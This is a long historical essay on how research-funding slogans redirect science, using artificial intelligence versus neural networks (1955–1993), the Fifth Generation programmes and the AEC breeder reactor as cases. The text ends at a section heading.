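# How programme slogans have redirected science, and what this implies for AI research priorities

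## What a programme slogan is and how its effect can be tested

A programme slogan is a short label that funders, politicians and researchers use to frame research and gather money and people for it. Examples include "War on Cancer", "nanotechnology" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which means roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Such slogans spread during the twentieth century, as governments became large sponsors of research and had to explain what they were funding. Companies and charitable foundations use them too.

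People disagree about how programme slogans affect science. Critics say that a successful slogan leads funders to back one approach and underfund its rivals, and that research on hazards tends to lose funding as a result. Sceptics reply that scientists mostly carry on as before and reword their grant applications. Defenders agree that money concentrates and think it should, because hard problems need many people working on the same thing. These claims can be checked against several cases in the history of science since the 1950s. They are worth checking now because AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, has acquired its own slogans, including "alignment" and "AI security".

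A slogan differs from the theory that accompanies it, though the two are easily confused. Laboratories can test the theory that viruses cause human cancers by looking for the viruses, but no experiment could refute "War on Cancer". A slogan also differs from an ordinary budget increase because it makes a public promise that researchers in other fields can cite. If a ministry raises spending on materials science by a tenth without promising the public anything, a chemist in another department has no reason to notice. If the ministry announces a nanotechnology programme, the same chemist has an incentive to ask whether chemistry counts as nanotechnology.

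The term need not be precise. Schauz and Kaldewey, in *Why Do Concepts Matter in Science Policy?*, describe the replacement of "pure science" by "basic research" in Cold War America as a communication strategy that helped scientists argue that research left to their own judgement would bring benefits in the long run. Scholars have attacked the distinction between basic and applied research for decades, yet universities and scientists still use it, with meanings that vary from country to country. But Schauz and Kaldewey think newer terms such as "mode 2" and "triple helix" mostly serve as rhetorical embellishment. Many policy terms therefore have little effect, and studying only the famous ones gives a biased sample.

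A vague term can also be used differently for promise and for risk. Van Lente, Coenen and colleagues, in *Expansions of Nanotechnology*, call nanotechnology "a rhetorical entity in the first place", which research and development later filled in. They also report that people apply "nano" to a very wide range of work when discussing its promise, but present the same technologies as less revolutionary when discussing risk. If that habit is general, it is a plausible reason why hazard research ends up small relative to the programme whose risks it is meant to study.

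### How a term turns into a field

*Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) gives the fullest account of the process. Rip and Voß use "umbrella term" to mean a broad label that links varied research to a promise made to society. Packaging science under a label is an old practice. In the 1910s and 1920s, promoters of "colloid science" presented it as the key to living matter, but mainly to other people with scientific interests. Today's promoters address ministries, companies and campaigners, so they must promise something those audiences care about.

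The sequence starts with that promise. Scientists offer a package and adjust it to the political agenda, sometimes in content and nearly always in terminology. Officials look for fields they can link to a public interest. Rip and Voß treat this as supply meeting demand, and a term takes hold when both sides find it useful. Britain's research councils, for instance, put £486 million behind "Ageing: lifelong health and wellbeing". With "the ageing society" established as a problem, scientists could speak of "ageing research" where they might otherwise have said "biogerontology".

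Then the phrase becomes a budget category. Officials write calls for proposals under it, and part of the slogan's original aim is usually lost when they do. *The Elasticity of Science*, by the economist Kyle Myers, describes this process at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Congress regularly attaches requests for particular topics to the agency's annual budget, and disease lobbies influence which topics it chooses. NIH staff then fold the requests into calls they design themselves. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress asked for work on the virus, but the call that covered a Zika vaccine sought countermeasures against a long list of pathogens.

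Funding calls pay for salaries, so hiring follows them. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, argues that funding drives the number of researchers across all disciplines combined. Individual fields can depart from this pattern. In biomedicine, the number of researchers has grown much faster than funding, so competition for grants is fierce. A field that recruited heavily under a slogan may therefore continue to need that slogan to attract funding.

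Training follows hiring. Rip and Voß note that an established term acquires specialised organisations, with courses and degrees. Students learn the field's methods there, and they learn fastest where the field has a theory joined to methods that other laboratories can easily copy, which the sociologist Joan Fujimura called a standardised package. A student who begins a doctorate in one of these organisations has no earlier line of work to give up.

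Eventually those students sit on the panels that judge proposals. The evidence for this last step is indirect. *Open Science as an Economic Institution* (Azoulay, 2024) summarises research on what happened to biomedical subfields when an eminent scientist died prematurely. The scientist's collaborators published far less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published more, enough to offset the loss. Outsiders entered less readily where the subfield was intellectually or socially close-knit, or where the scientist had left behind loyal successors. This is good evidence that insiders can keep newcomers out, but it concerns dominant individuals and doesn't measure what happens when a whole generation of reviewers has trained under one term. NIH procedure offers some further support, since the agency convenes a separate review panel for each targeted call.

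Scientists can use a good phrase to get money from the state, but Rip and Voß insist that the pressure also runs in the opposite direction. Once a term has won resources, the sponsor has grounds to ask for what the term promised. The Dutch consortium NanoNed, which ran from 2003 to 2010, could describe its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor, also funded mostly with public money, had to frame much of its work around energy, water, health and food. By then a scientist in the field could leave the term behind "only at a cost".

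Rip and Voß also explain why a failed promise may not end a programme. In the 1990s, when "the information superhighway" was in fashion, city governments invested in projects that did not work, blamed the failures on circumstances, and invested in more. Rip and Voß base their account on case studies and on fields in which, as they acknowledge, both had funded projects. They explain how a term could change research but do not estimate how much research changed.

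### Redirection, relabelling and crowding out

When research is funded under a slogan, three different things can happen. They look similar at first glance because, in each case, the slogan's word appears in more titles over time.

Redirection means that researchers change what they work on because of the slogan or its money. Evidence for it would be the same people using new materials and methods and citing different literature, and doing so more than comparable researchers who did not receive the money. Relabelling means that researchers use the slogan's words to describe work they would have done anyway, so their vocabulary changes but their materials, methods and citations do not. Rip and Voß found a "grey zone" of this kind in sustainability research, between dedicated efforts and old projects under new names, and nanotechnology had one too. Crowding out means that other research loses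 money or people because the favoured programme gains them. The evidence for this has to come from the losing side, such as grants that stopped, posts that moved, or a fixed total from which the new programme took its share.

These can all occur in one programme. Relabelling an unfashionable line of research with a fashionable name can protect it from being crowded out, but it also leads the funder to believe it is paying for more of the new work than it is.

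A study of European and American health research comes close to a model test. Funders had been asking for work closer to patients and health systems. In *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to sort the titles and abstracts of 26,510 funded projects into five levels, from basic biomedical research through treatment, diagnosis and population risk to health policy. The classifier's first training set was 50 projects that they had sorted by hand. They also examined the publications that the projects produced. For comparison, they used the European Research Council, which issues no topic-defined calls, and several NIH programmes driven largely by researchers' own proposals.

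In the European Union's collaborative programmes, where officials write strategic calls, the project descriptions shifted markedly towards diagnosis, populations and health systems. The publications shifted more moderately, and basic biomedical research remained central to them. The comparison programmes were more stable. Relabelling could explain the gap between descriptions and publications, but so could other things. Laboratory work may yield more papers per euro than a clinical trial does, and some teams surely meant what they wrote but fell short. Even the shift in publications may not be redirection in the strict sense, because the EU may have picked different teams without changing what any of them wanted to study. The method does show very well that a count of project titles overstates the change.

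The counterfactual problem underlies all of this. If an approach grew tenfold after politicians adopted its slogan, it might have grown anyway because of a new instrument or a promising early result, which may also be why the politicians chose it. A rival approach that declined might have failed even with ample funding. Historians can see what the funded approach produced, but they can only guess what its rival would have produced if it had been funded instead.

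The NIH calls show that growth after a call can overstate or understate the money's effect, depending on why the funder chose the topic. The lobbying that influences Congress tends to favour diseases that impose a heavy burden and offer good scientific opportunities, so some of the growth after a call on such a disease would have happened anyway. NIH staff, on the other hand, told Myers that they write calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas in which the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, as director of the National Institute of Mental Health, likewise spoke of opening up fields that had been "relatively neglected". Growth after a call of this second kind understates the money's effect, since the field would have stagnated without it.

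Researchers can partly address these problems by checking whether the growth began before the slogan, or by comparing a country that adopted it with one that did not. To avoid relying on hindsight, it helps to define a neglected direction as a line of research that competent people thought promising at the time, but that lost support or never got it. A later revival is stronger evidence that the line had been viable, although it may have depended on tools that did not exist earlier.

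### The price of changing a scientist's mind

The best estimate, from Myers, is that it takes a lot of money to redirect researchers. Myers used the NIH's "requests for applications", calls that set money aside for a stated topic. Scientists can either move towards that topic to compete for the money or stay with their own and apply to the agency's much larger open competitions.

To measure how far a scientist would have to move, Myers compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine employs to find related articles. It scores two documents *a* and *b* as

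Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), with *w*(*j*, *x*) = λ(*j*, *x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*)).

The sum runs over topics *j*. The quantity λ rises with the number of times a topic occurs in the document, and *f* is how common the topic is across the literature. Two abstracts therefore score a lot if both repeatedly mention a rare virus, but little if both mention cells.

The data cover about 140,000 scientists who could have applied, which gives 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call. Scientists applied in roughly one pair in 1,800. Myers estimated how the chance of applying varied with the amount of money offered and with the similarity between the call's topic and the scientist's own work. The ratio of the two effects gives the extra money needed to keep a scientist just as willing to apply when the topic is less similar to their work.

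Competition complicates the estimate. A call may attract many applicants for reasons the economist cannot see, and their number then looks like a cause of further applications. Myers therefore replaced the actual number of rivals with the number a scientist would expect. To calculate it, Myers predicted each scientist's chance of entering from similarity and the features of the call, then added up everyone else's predicted chances.

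A shift of one standard deviation in similarity was worth a fourfold increase in expected funding, and one standard deviation is a small shift. Myers gives the example of a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine in the same animals, and an average one would be a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, still in rhesus monkeys. Getting the team to choose the average project over the close one would take four times the expected funding. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that the effect of similarity on applying rises steeply and is roughly 100 times as large in the top percentile as at the 80th.

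An earlier version of the paper put the price at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) summarised that version and added that many researchers went back to their primary interests when the award ended. This second-hand report of a draft deserves less weight, but it is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

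Targeted money may still be well spent. The published paper finds that the scientists who answer targeted calls may be productive enough to more than cover the extra cost, whereas the 2018 abstract had costs and benefits roughly equal. The fourfold price is the same in both versions.

If it takes this much money to persuade an established scientist to change topic even slightly, we should expect many to relabel their existing work instead. Where a field did change within a few years, the most likely explanation is that new people entered it, since students and newly hired staff have less prior work to abandon. Job security also seems to matter. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms to a national sample of American academics. Longer grants made respondents more willing to take risks, but only if they already had tenure.

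The fourfold figure probably overstates how strongly scientists would resist a dominant slogan. Myers's scientists could always apply to the open competitions instead, and the model holds the value of that alternative fixed. If one slogan captures most of a field's budget, that alternative disappears. Scientists who keep their research direction then go without funding, so they may switch for much less than four times the money. The estimate fits a modest programme inside a large and varied funding system, such as the NIH.

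### Counting topics

To say that a field has narrowed, one needs a number. The effective number of topics is one divided by the sum of the squared topic shares:

*N* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²),

where each *p* is the fraction of the field's papers, money or people in one topic. Take four topics with a quarter of the work each. Each share squared is 0.0625, the four together make 0.25, and *N* is 4. Now let one topic hold 85 per cent and the other three 5 per cent each. The squares add up to 0.7225 + 0.0075 = 0.73, and *N* falls to about 1.4. There are still four topics on the list, but the field is not much more varied than one with a single topic.

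The measure depends on how the topics are divided. If someone splits the 85 per cent topic into two topics of equal size, *N* rises from 1.4 to about 2.7, even though no researcher has done anything differently. Comparisons over time make sense only when the categories stay the same, and slogans tend to change them.

A fall in *N* is also not evidence of crowding out. Suppose the field with four equal topics had a budget of 100, so that each topic received 25. Ten years later the budget is 1,000 and the shares are 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent. The field has narrowed drastically by this measure, but each of the small topics now receives 50, twice what it had. Whether the researchers on these topics count as neglected depends on what they could have done with more money, which is the counterfactual problem again. Absolute sums therefore belong next to the shares wherever the records allow.

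For any programme that raised money under a slogan, the first question is which people and how much money moved, and whether the work changed or only its description. The second is what was neglected, by the standards of competent people at the time. The third is what happened to safety research, which may have grown with the programme, lagged behind it or lost its independence. The programme's defenders also need a hearing on their own terms, because some argue that the slogan changed very little, and others that it changed a great deal and that the change was right.

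## The name "artificial intelligence" and the neglect of neural networks, 1955 to 1993

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding request. In early 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer seminar of about ten people. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, the foundation's Robert Morison was unsure whether it would fund such a visionary project. At the end of August, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) submitted a written application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they expected a significant advance on at least one part of the problem in a single summer.

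The proposal has seven topics, including language, abstraction, self-improvement and creativity. The third is "neuron nets", or how to arrange simplified nerve cells into networks that form concepts. The proposal names more earlier researchers for this topic than for any other, including two of the four proposers. Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets and written a doctoral thesis on them, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had simulated them on computers. So the name "artificial intelligence" did not exclude neural networks when its inventors first used it.

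It did exclude "cybernetics", the mathematician Norbert Wiener's word for the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which was then the umbrella term for much of this work. McCarthy (1988), in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, wrote that he invented the new term partly to escape the association with cybernetics. *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024) reprints the passage. McCarthy thought cybernetics was misguided in concentrating on analog feedback, in which a machine corrects its course using continuous signals. He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener "as a guru" or to argue with him. This is one man's recollection after three decades, but it shows that a new label can help a junior researcher set an agenda without deferring to the senior figure in the field, a use that has little to do with raising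 money.

Wiener was also the best-known scientist to warn about automation. In 1960 he argued in *Science* that people must make sure the purpose they put into a fast machine is the one they really want. Neither side in the dispute that followed built a research programme around that problem, so there was hardly any safety research to displace.

### Symbols and perceptrons

Within about ten years, "artificial intelligence" had come to mean mainly one approach, symbolic AI. A symbolic program stores facts and goals as expressions made of symbols and transforms them according to rules. To solve a problem, it generates candidate expressions and modifies them until one is a solution, using rules of thumb to avoid trying every possibility. McCarthy's programming language LISP made this much easier because it stores data in chains, so a program can insert or delete a symbol without moving the others.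 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the approach's founders, later stated its premise that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

In symbolic AI the programmer supplies the knowledge, whereas a neural network learns it from examples. The most famous early network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reconstructs its history from papers and from interviews with many of the people involved.

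The first machine, the Mark 1, had a square "retina" of 400 inputs. Fixed connections ran from these to 512 association units, with at most 40 connections to each unit. Adjustable connections ran from the association units to eight output units. An output unit multiplies each signal it receives by the strength, or weight, of the connection, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. When the answer is wrong, the training procedure shifts the weights towards the right answer. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights sorts the examples correctly, the procedure will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections.

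Rosenblatt's sponsors promoted the perceptron at least as extravagantly as anyone promoted AI. After a press conference in July 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. Rosenblatt had demonstrated a computer simulation that correctly classified a square as being on the left or right of a field in 97 of 100 trials. It could not recognise a square as the same shape in a new position, because it compared images by how much they overlapped. Rosenblatt acknowledged this limitation in his technical papers.

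A more basic limit comes from having only one layer of adjustable weights. Consider an output unit with two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0). Let the weights be *a* and *b*, and the threshold *t*. The unit can easily compute "and", which means firing only when both inputs are on: set both weights to 1 and the threshold to 1.5. Now suppose it should compute "exclusive or", which means firing when exactly one input is on. That imposes four conditions:

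- Neither input is on, so the unit must stay silent: 0 ≤ *t*.
- Only the first is on, so it must fire: *a* > *t*.
- Only the second is on, so it must fire: *b* > *t*.
- Both are on, so it must stay silent: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative by the first condition, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* exceeds *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find them.

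One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. If the weights *a* and *b* are both 1 and the output threshold is 0.5, a single active input produces a total of 1, and the output fires. Two active inputs produce 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the output does not fire. Researchers knew this well. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive or to illustrate the weakness of single-layer machines and observed that machines with several layers could compute any such function. But nobody had a general rule for learning the weights leading into the hidden units.

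### What Minsky and Papert proved and what they guessed

Minsky moved from neural networks to symbolic AI and became the perceptron's chief critic. In the early 1960s he and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had joined him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out to establish what perceptrons could not do. They published their book, *Perceptrons*, in 1969.

*Perceptrons* goes further than the exclusive-or example to which popular accounts often reduce it. Minsky and Papert analysed the machine with its association units and asked how many inputs the best-connected unit needed, a number they called the order of the perceptron. Exclusive or on two inputs needs an order of two, since one association unit connected to both is enough. The general version is parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of active inputs is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that parity requires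 at least one unit connected to the whole retina. On the Mark 1 that unit would have needed 400 connections, ten times the permitted number. It would also have defeated the purpose of the design, which was to combine many simple, local observations.

They proved something similar about connectedness, which is whether a figure is in one piece. Here too the order grows with the size of the retina. The proof is short for perceptrons whose units each cover only a small patch. It uses four long figures that differ only at their ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end joins them, but changing both leaves two pieces again. No unit covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the total simply add. To classify the first three figures correctly, each change must push the total over the threshold by itself. Both changes together push it higher still, and the machine wrongly classifies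 the fourth figure as a single piece. The arithmetic is the same as for exclusive or, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer can solve both problems with a short program. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. This is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but a poor one if the aim is a useful machine. Block's better reply was that perceptron researchers had always regarded the single-layer machine as a first step, while the critics were treating it as the finished design.

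Minsky and Papert's book proved no such limits for machines with several adjustable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important problem, and allowed that someone might yet find a powerful learning theorem. Many readers still took the book as a proof against neural networks in general. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, blames this on AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism that would explain everything, and says that more than half of the book reports things perceptrons can do. Neural networks were popular again by then, so he had a reason to soften his position. But he also admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he had thought neural networks were wasting money and effort.

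### Why neural networks declined

Two of the three main American groups had already left the field by 1969, so the dates do not fit the usual account that the book ended it.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University built networks called Madalines but could not find a way to train more than one layer. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1966 the group had switched to adaptive filters, which use the same learning rule to remove interference from signals and which worked very well. The second group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had a machine called Minos and got stuck on the same training problem, which Charles Rosen, one of its leaders, described as the most critical one they faced. SRI's money for neural networks ran out in 1966. The lack of a training method explains both departures better than Perceptrons does, because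 the book was not published until 1969.

Funders influenced where researchers went next. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) provided about 75 per cent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. It concentrated its support on a few centres, chiefly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, where symbolic AI dominated. This gave researchers there privileged access to computers, which were scarce and very expensive. SRI's neural network group had no computer for simulations until 1964. When its money ran out, the group proposed a mobile robot, later named Shakey, and hired Minsky's former student Bertram Raphael to teach its members LISP. Rosen recalled that persuading ARPA to fund the robot took a year and a half to two years, partly because some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons.

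SRI is a clear case of redirection, since the same people took up new methods and a new kind of machine. Unlike Myers's medical researchers, who could fall back on other grants, Rosen's group had run out of money and of ideas for improving Minos. The group could adopt symbolic AI quickly because it came as a standardised package, with a theory, a language and people who could teach both.

Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons but struggled to fund the research. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. Denicoff's office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. A Cornell colleague remembered larger grants, of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and blamed their loss on the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's 1970 budget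 that required research to have direct military relevance. The two men remembered different sums, but neither blamed the book. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

The dates are a better defence of the book than of Minsky and Papert, because Minsky had already published criticisms of perceptrons in 1961, debated Rosenblatt at conferences and advised SRI as a consultant. The book probably had most of its effect on newcomers. Minsky told a journalist in 1981 that it was "too good", because it had settled the easy conjectures and left students with nothing to do. DARPA's 1988 study of neural networks says the agency largely abandoned them after Minsky and Papert's criticism, but DARPA had been backing the symbolic laboratories since the early 1960s. In a later article, Olazaran attributes this "official" version to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy.

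Olazaran's own theory is open to question. Olazaran assumes from the start that a rival's technical superiority results from the end of a controversy and so cannot have caused it. This leaves little room for the possibility that training several layers was simply too hard in 1965, as the engineers in Olazaran's interviews describe.

It is unclear whether more money would have produced a solution sooner. In the 1960s the field had no idea for a workable training method, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. Paul Werbos set out a workable method in a Harvard thesis in 1974, but AI researchers almost entirely ignored it for about a decade. The main obstacle by then was that too few people were looking for such a method.

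The neglect depended partly on who counted as working on AI. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the leading collection of early AI papers, because they judged progress in them "barely discernible". In 1976 Newell and Simon counted the absence of "specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for the symbolic approach. That argument was partly circular, since most American AI funding had gone to symbolic research for more than ten years. Meanwhile, related work continued under other names. Widrow's learning rule was used in modems, antennas and telephone echo cancellers, and researchers in Europe continued to study neural networks as models of the brain and of memory. A survey of AI projects alone would therefore exaggerate how much of this work had disappeared.

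### The Fifth Generation and the programmes that answered it

The next big slogan came from Japan, where the Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year project in October 1981 to build "Fifth Generation" computers. Olazaran puts the budget at $850 million. Engineers already counted computer generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. The new name continued the count, but the fifth generation was to differ mainly in how people programmed it. The name made a risky research choice sound like the next step in an accepted sequence.

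That choice was logic programming. ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, a statement from the institute that ran the work, describes "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the core function of future computing. A logic program consists of facts and rules. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can work out who Yumi's grandmother is without a programmer specifying the steps. Many such inferences are independent, so ICOT planned to run them on many processors at once. Its researchers, who came from Japanese computer and electronics companies, built sequential "inference machines" and then parallel ones.

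The commercial hopes rested on expert systems, which combine a store of specialist knowledge with a procedure for drawing inferences from it. A medical system might contain several hundred of a doctor's rules for diagnosing infections. Feigenbaum, who had by then co-founded two companies that sold AI software, helped to raise the alarm in America with a book on the Japanese project, written with the journalist Pamela McCorduck. A scathing review in The New York Review of Books summarised the great discovery behind expert systems as the finding that a computer would do better at a real-world task if it were given some knowledge of that task.

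Governments took the challenge more seriously, and within three years there were large programmes on both sides of the Atlantic.

| Programme | Years | Money | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1993 | ¥54 billion | Parallel machines for logic programming |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | A driverless military vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a naval planning system, based on expert systems, vision, speech and parallel computers |
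| Alvey, Britain | 1983–1988 | £350 million, including £150 million from industry | Chips, software engineering, better interfaces and "intelligent knowledge-based systems" |
| ESPRIT, first phase, European Community | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion ECU, half from industry | Microelectronics, software, office systems, automated manufacturing and advanced information processing |

American computer companies also set up a joint research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation.

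These programmes differed from the Japanese one. Only Japan organised everything around logic programming, and much of the European money went to chips and ordinary software. ESPRIT also arose partly from a broader worry about competition from Japan and America. But the AI work the programmes funded relied heavily on the same idea, that machines would become intelligent by storing expert knowledge and reasoning from it. Neural networks had no comparable place in any of them. ESPRIT's neural network projects, Annie and Pygmalion, started only in 1989 or 1990.

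The countries had influenced one another in reaching this view. Japan had taken expert systems largely from American research and logic programming from European research. American and European officials then treated Japan's investment as a reason to spend more on their own versions. Funding the same thing as a rival is also safer for an official, because a shared failure is easier to explain to a minister than missing a rival's success. The four programmes were less diversified than they could appear, since any fundamental weakness in expert systems would show up in all of them.

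Companies found many commercial uses for expert systems in the early 1980s, but symbolic programs remained poor at recognising speech and images and at common-sense reasoning. Strategic Computing demonstrated a driverless vehicle but did not produce one the army could use. The Alvey programme brought British universities and companies together without making the country's computer industry competitive again.

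Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts Japan's investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, about half of the announced $850 million. The shortfall was larger in yen because the yen had risen a lot in the meantime. ICOT declared its prototype complete in 1992, "ready to challenge new and larger knowledge processing applications". By then, however, ordinary processors had become so fast and cheap that companies had little reason to buy a special machine for logic programming.

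The project's defenders judge it as research. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) credits it with showing that logic could serve as a single, efficient framework for designing hardware and software, and with "enormous gains" from parallel processing. The project employed around 100 young engineers, who gained experience of parallel computing when few people had any. ICOT also gave its software away and hosted foreign researchers, some of them on American government grants.

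These benefits were real, though the people best able to assess them were seldom neutral. Bibel had spent a career on automated reasoning. *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), which offers an "insider's view", was written by a parallel logic programming researcher who had spent a year at the institute. Training engineers is a weak argument for this particular programme, because any ambitious computing project would have trained them. The work on parallel machines is a better argument, because people would need to know how to program many processors at once whichever approach to AI succeeded.

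### How neural networks came back

While governments were planning these programmes, a few psychologists, physicists and computer scientists were reviving neural networks in small meetings. Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organised one at La Jolla, California, in 1979, for people who did not know they were doing similar work. A group at the University of California, San Diego, formed in 1981 around the psychologist David Rumelhart and called its subject "parallel distributed processing". Jerome Feldman, who took part in a series of later gatherings, described them to Olazaran as "a small kind of revolutionary cell". Some members, including Rumelhart, had worked on symbolic models and become frustrated with how badly these handled errors and incomplete information.

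Technical results followed quickly. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a network that physicists could analyse with mathematics they already knew. In 1985 David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described the Boltzmann machine, which could train hidden units, and in 1986 the San Diego group popularised back-propagation, a simpler method. A perceptron's units are all-or-nothing, so a small change in a weight usually has no visible effect and gives no clue about which way to adjust it. Back-propagation uses units that respond smoothly. One can then calculate how the error at the output, *E*, would change with any weight *w*, however deep in the network, by working backwards from the output one layer at a time. Training changes each weight by

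Δ*w* = −η × ∂*E*/∂*w*,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If increasing a weight would increase the error, the rule reduces that weight.

The San Diego group used back-propagation to train a network to compute exclusive or. The training took 2,232 repetitions of the cycle, which Papert thought could be read either as proof that neural networks were viable or as a sign that they were barely viable. Much larger networks trained by back-propagation later became the basis of deep learning.

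The field then grew very fast. Olazaran cites estimates by Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT that the number of researchers rose from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. A meeting in 1985 drew 60 people, and one in San Diego in 1987 drew 1,500. In a 1990 survey, three-quarters of the 700 respondents had entered the field since 1984, with electrical engineering, physics and computer science the most common backgrounds. When Widrow went to a conference in Utah in 1986, nobody recognised him, and he had to raise his hand when a speaker mentioned his 1963 work.

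So researchers could still pursue neural networks despite the large programmes. Cheaper computers had made it less expensive to try an unfashionable idea, and the programmes' interest in parallel computing may have helped, because a neural network consists of many units working at once. But the San Diego researchers complained to DARPA in 1986 that their field had been short of money for at least a decade. They had an incentive to say this because they were asking for funds, but the long indifference to Werbos's thesis suggests that they had a point.

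The funders arrived after the main breakthroughs. DARPA began its study of neural networks in October 1987, and the study led to a proposal for a $390 million programme over eight years. Jasper Lupo, the manager who sponsored it, reportedly called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". DARPA settled for $33 million over 28 months. One of the programme's goals was to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other methods on the same tasks, such as recognising continuous speech, which might have been useful in the 1960s.

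## The breeder reactor and the neglect of reactor safety research, 1962 to 1983

ARPA was the largest funder of American AI research, but the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was almost the only funder of reactor research. It owned the national laboratories that designed reactors. It also promoted nuclear power to electricity companies and licensed the plants they built. During the 1960s the AEC made the fast breeder reactor its top civilian priority. "Breeder" describes a type of machine and has a much more fixed meaning than "artificial intelligence", so the breeder was a programme goal that politicians promoted like a slogan. The episode therefore provides better evidence about the effects of concentrated funding and control than about the effects of wording.

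### The promise of unlimited fuel

Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, whose atoms split readily when a neutron hits them, but which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can absorb a neutron and then decay into plutonium-239, another good fuel. A breeder surrounds its core with a "blanket" of uranium-238 to make plutonium this way.

A breeder reactor needs enough neutrons to both sustain the reaction and make new fuel. Each atom that splits releases between two and three neutrons on average. One must split another atom to keep the reaction going, and a second must make a new plutonium atom to replace the one that split. If enough neutrons remain after losses to convert further atoms, the reactor makes more fuel than it burns. For example, if it makes 120 new atoms for every 100 it consumes, the extra 20 can help start another reactor.

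Plutonium gives more spare neutrons when fast neutrons split it, but water slows neutrons down. The AEC's preferred design therefore used liquid sodium as the coolant, although sodium reacts strongly with water and is hard to work with. The reward seemed worth the trouble because, according to a history by Idaho National Laboratory, a typical commercial reactor burned only about one per cent of the uranium in its core.

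In a 1962 report, the AEC told President Kennedy that breeders would be crucial because fossil fuels and uranium-235 would both run out. The fullest account of what followed is Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By 1970 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was calling the breeder "a priority national goal". Chet Holifield, who chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, called it "indispensable" and complained that progress was too slow.

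On 4 June 1971 President Nixon told Congress that the breeder was "our best hope today" for economical clean energy, and promised a successful demonstration by 1980. Nixon was impressed by the technology but also wanted Holifield's help with reorganising the government. A federal court opinion later compared the pledge to Kennedy's promise to put an American on the moon.

Few people in the field disputed the goal. Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, recalled becoming "obsessed with the idea that humankind's whole future depended on the breeder", but he disagreed with the AEC about which breeder to build.

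### Two breeders and one office

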